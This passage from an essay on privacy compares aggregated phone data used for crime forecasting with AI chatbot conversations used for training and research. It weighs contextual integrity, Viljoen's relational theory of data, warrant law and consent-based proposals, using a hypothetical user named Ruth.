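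American law may protect chats better than phone data in one respect. The Stored Communications Act restricts how the government can obtain people's communications from the companies that store them. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the act covers both a user's prompts and the model's answers. For more than 20 years, courts have treated what people send to websites as electronic communications, even though a computer receives it. A federal agent who sought a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data also cited the act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied a template.

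If Pfefferkorn is right, American police need a warrant to obtain the text of a chat from a developer. But the argument is about government access, so it wouldn't stop a developer from training on the chat. The ePrivacy rules do restrict that kind of reuse by phone operators.

### What is easier with conversations

Consent is a better safeguard against a model that repeats Ruth's words than against a crime map. She can't use a phone without creating network records, but she can turn off training, delete a chat, or decide not to tell a chatbot about her ankles. Leaving the phone count wouldn't change the patrols on Elm Road, whereas a model can't memorise chats that its developer leaves out of training.

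Consent has limits even where refusing works. IAPP points out that one developer's training setting also affects how long it keeps chats, so users can't decide the two separately. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that consent assumes people can understand everything relevant when they agree, a problem that clearer privacy policies can't fix. Few users could predict what a developer might do with a chat over several years. Turning off a setting also doesn't protect Ruth if her sister writes about her.

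Developers can often trace a chat to the person who wrote it, whereas someone who receives only a table of counts can't trace those counts to individuals. This link lets a developer delete a user's chats, hear an appeal against a ban or shut down a network of spam accounts. Governments can also use it to identify users, a risk that the counts don't create.

American police have used geofence warrants to ask Google for data on everyone whose phone was near a given place at a given time. According to Pfefferkorn, these grew to more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States, and Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. Pfefferkorn warns that police could make similar requests for everyone who typed a particular prompt. The warrant for the ChatGPT user's data sought one account, but if OpenAI can find an account from a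 prompt and its answer, it can probably find every account that was used to enter that prompt. Such a search could turn up Ruth's account because of her thriller about a gunman in a hospital.

Developers could follow Google's example and make themselves unable to read users' conversations. Meta has tried to do this with an incognito mode that processes messages in isolated hardware. Christakis welcomes the approach in the second part of the study (June 2026) because the police, courts and hackers can't easily get a conversation from a company that can't read it. But the company also can't step in if a user is planning to hurt someone.

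Operators that publish counts don't face this trade-off, because a crime forecast never needs to identify Ruth. Preventing an attack like the one at Tumbler Ridge, however, may depend on identifying the person planning it. Developers could compromise by scanning chats as they arrive, keeping the few that reviewers judge dangerous, and quickly deleting the link between the rest and their authors. Software would still examine everyone's chats, but there would be much less for a government to demand later.

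Keeping research separate from enforcement would also help, but it is difficult. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that when a study reveals groups of conversations that break Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated results to its safety staff. That seems justified for serious abuse, but users whose chats go into a sociology study would probably not expect it.

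### Contextual integrity: whether information goes where people expect

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argues that every social context has its own norms about information, and that people's privacy is violated when information moves in ways that break them. Under this theory, whether information is secret matters less than whether it is shared appropriately. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss a test result with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

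*Contextual Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on the theory, describes each flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, attributes and transmission principle. The attributes are the type of information, and the transmission principle is the condition under which it moves. Here are three flows of information involving Ruth:

| | Her phone bill | A crime map | Training on her chat |
|---|---|---|---|
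| Subject | Ruth | Everyone near Elm Road | Ruth |
| Sender | The network | Her operator | Ruth |
| Recipient | The billing department | The police | The developer, and possibly the model's users |
| Attributes | Times, lengths and antennas of calls | Number of phones each hour | Age, symptoms and medicine |
| Transmission principle | Only to charge her | No restriction, once the data are anonymous | Allowed unless she opts out |

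The bill matches what people expect of a phone company. For the crime map, the data goes to a different recipient under looser conditions, and many subscribers would be surprised that their operator helps the police choose which streets to patrol. The theory therefore gives a reason to object to the map even if nobody can identify Ruth from it.

But contextual integrity doesn't fit counts very well. Applying it requires knowing whose information is moving, and a total of 340 phones isn't information about anyone in particular. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), also by Nissenbaum, raises a related difficulty about mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates, which seem to mean nothing by themselves and which the theory's norms therefore don't cover at all. An hourly phone count similarly seems unrelated to crime until someone trains a model to find a connection.

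The theory is more useful for conversations. When Ruth asks about her blood pressure tablets, the closest familiar situation is a talk with a pharmacist, who wouldn't pass her words on so that strangers could get better answers. A complaint about a spreadsheet formula is more like feedback to a software company, which most people expect the company to use. This suggests that developers should leave health conversations out of training by default but could reasonably include many about software, whereas a single switch treats both the same.

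It can also justify some referrals to the police without the user's consent. Therapists keep confidences, but in many places they have a duty to act if a patient seriously threatens someone. Confidentiality with that exception is an established norm, and reporting every violent fantasy would break it.

*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, describes contextual integrity as possibly the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. The main difficulty in applying the theory to chatbots is that it depends on established norms, and chatbots are too new to have many. If people get used to developers training on everything they type, this might come to count as normal under the theory, and the companies that set the defaults would have helped to create the norm. Borrowing norms from older professions avoids this problem, but people will disagree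 about which profession a chatbot resembles.

### Viljoen's account of data as relations between people

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another, so that they can apply what they learn from some people to others. Viljoen distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the horizontal relation between that person and everyone else who shares some relevant feature.

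Ruth has a vertical relation with her phone operator through her contract, and horizontal relations with other people, including some she has never met. If a crime model learned a pattern from Elm Road and flagged similar streets across the city, her phone data would have contributed a little to the patrols on those streets.

Viljoen divides most proposals for reform into those that would give people more control over their data and those that would treat data as property and pay people for it. Both kinds deal only with the vertical relation. Ruth might consent to the use of her phone records and receive £5 a month for them, but residents of the other flagged streets would get neither the choice nor the money.

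On this account, when a use of data is wrong, the reason is often that it creates or worsens inequality between groups. The same count of phones might therefore be acceptable for planning a bus route but wrong for a crime map that concentrates police stops in poor areas. Current law does not distinguish between these uses once the count is anonymous. Viljoen proposes that democratic institutions weigh the interests of everyone affected, instead of leaving the decision to private agreements.

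This explains the harm from crime maps better than contextual integrity does. It also gives a fairer view of training, whose effects on other people are mostly good. If Ruth's chat helps a model explain side effects more clearly, patients who never shared anything benefit. A rule based only on individual control takes account of Ruth's refusal but not of this benefit to others.

The account is less helpful when a model repeats Ruth's phone number, which wrongs one person and doesn't depend on inequality. Viljoen allows for this, presenting unjust relations between groups as an addition to the harm done to individuals. Giving the decision to democratic institutions is also difficult, because a city might vote for more patrols on Elm Road over the objections of the people who live there. For phone data, a city council could at least make the decision. An AI developer has users in nearly every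 country, and it's unclear which public should decide what its model learns from them.

### The case for using aggregated data more widely

Not using data also has downsides, and these too fall on people nobody consulted. Lepri and colleagues warn of a "missed chance for innovation" if companies keep behavioural data to themselves. They cite research that used phone data to predict the spread of disease, estimate exposure to air pollution and follow people's movements after earthquakes. The benefits are greatest in poor countries, where governments have few surveys. They also point out that officials who allocate resources without such data have a long record of bias and corruption.

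Anthropic makes a similar case for AI conversations, which a handful of companies hold. Outside researchers can use the companies' own analyses, which often focus on what the companies want to know, or public collections of chats, which contain more casual use. A government that wants to know how AI is changing work or medicine needs better data than either source provides.

This is a persuasive argument for making aggregated data available, but the benefits vary greatly between uses, so a good record in public health doesn't justify sending phone counts to the police. Knowing where people went after an earthquake can save lives within days, while mobility data have usually improved crime forecasts only slightly.

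### What the London authors later proposed

The 2015 article about crime in London presented aggregation as leaving little if any privacy concern. A year later, *The Tyranny of Data?*, which shares four of its five authors with that article, went much further. It called for individuals to own and control their personal data, algorithms to be open to scrutiny, and communities to help test policies before governments adopted them.

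To give people control over their data, they propose personal data stores, which are secure collections of data whose owners decide who can use them. In Enigma, one system they discuss, analysts could run a study on people's phone data but see only the results, and the people would be paid. They write that algorithms should use personal information only with explicit consent. They list privacy in aggregated data as a separate requirement and don't explain whether an operator needs consent to produce the aggregates. If it does, the London study would not have met their consent requirement. For AI, explicit consent would mean that training on users' conversations is off by default.

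To make algorithms more accountable, they recommend using models that people can understand for decisions that affect individuals or groups, even if those models are somewhat less accurate. They also describe the Open Algorithms project (OPAL), whose partners included the phone operator Orange and the MIT Media Lab. OPAL was designed to send "the code to the data". A researcher would request an approved statistic, such as a map of population density, and a certified program would calculate it on the company's servers.

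Anthropic's 2026 studies used much the same approach as OPAL. Outside researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them on Anthropic's servers, and only the results left the servers. This is safer than giving datathon contestants a large dataset. But the published results can still reveal something about the underlying data, and the company still decides which questions to allow, so this approach needs outside oversight as well as good software.

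The living lab, a community of volunteers who try out new uses of data in everyday life, is the proposal that comes closest to dealing with group harm. More than 100 Italian families took part in one for over three years, sharing phone data and information about their spending. Another was planned in Bogotá, where the city government, businesses and residents would work together on transport and safety. Before using a crime map, a police force could similarly ask residents of the flagged streets how it should respond to a flag, for example with better lighting instead of more stops. However, Lepri and colleagues don't give residents a veto, and volunteers may not represent the people the police stop most.

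Developers could recruit volunteers too, but a small group can't easily represent all their users. Some of the outside researchers' questions worked well on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but produced misleading categories on Claude's real traffic. Volunteers may be more useful in helping decide what a developer should be allowed to study.
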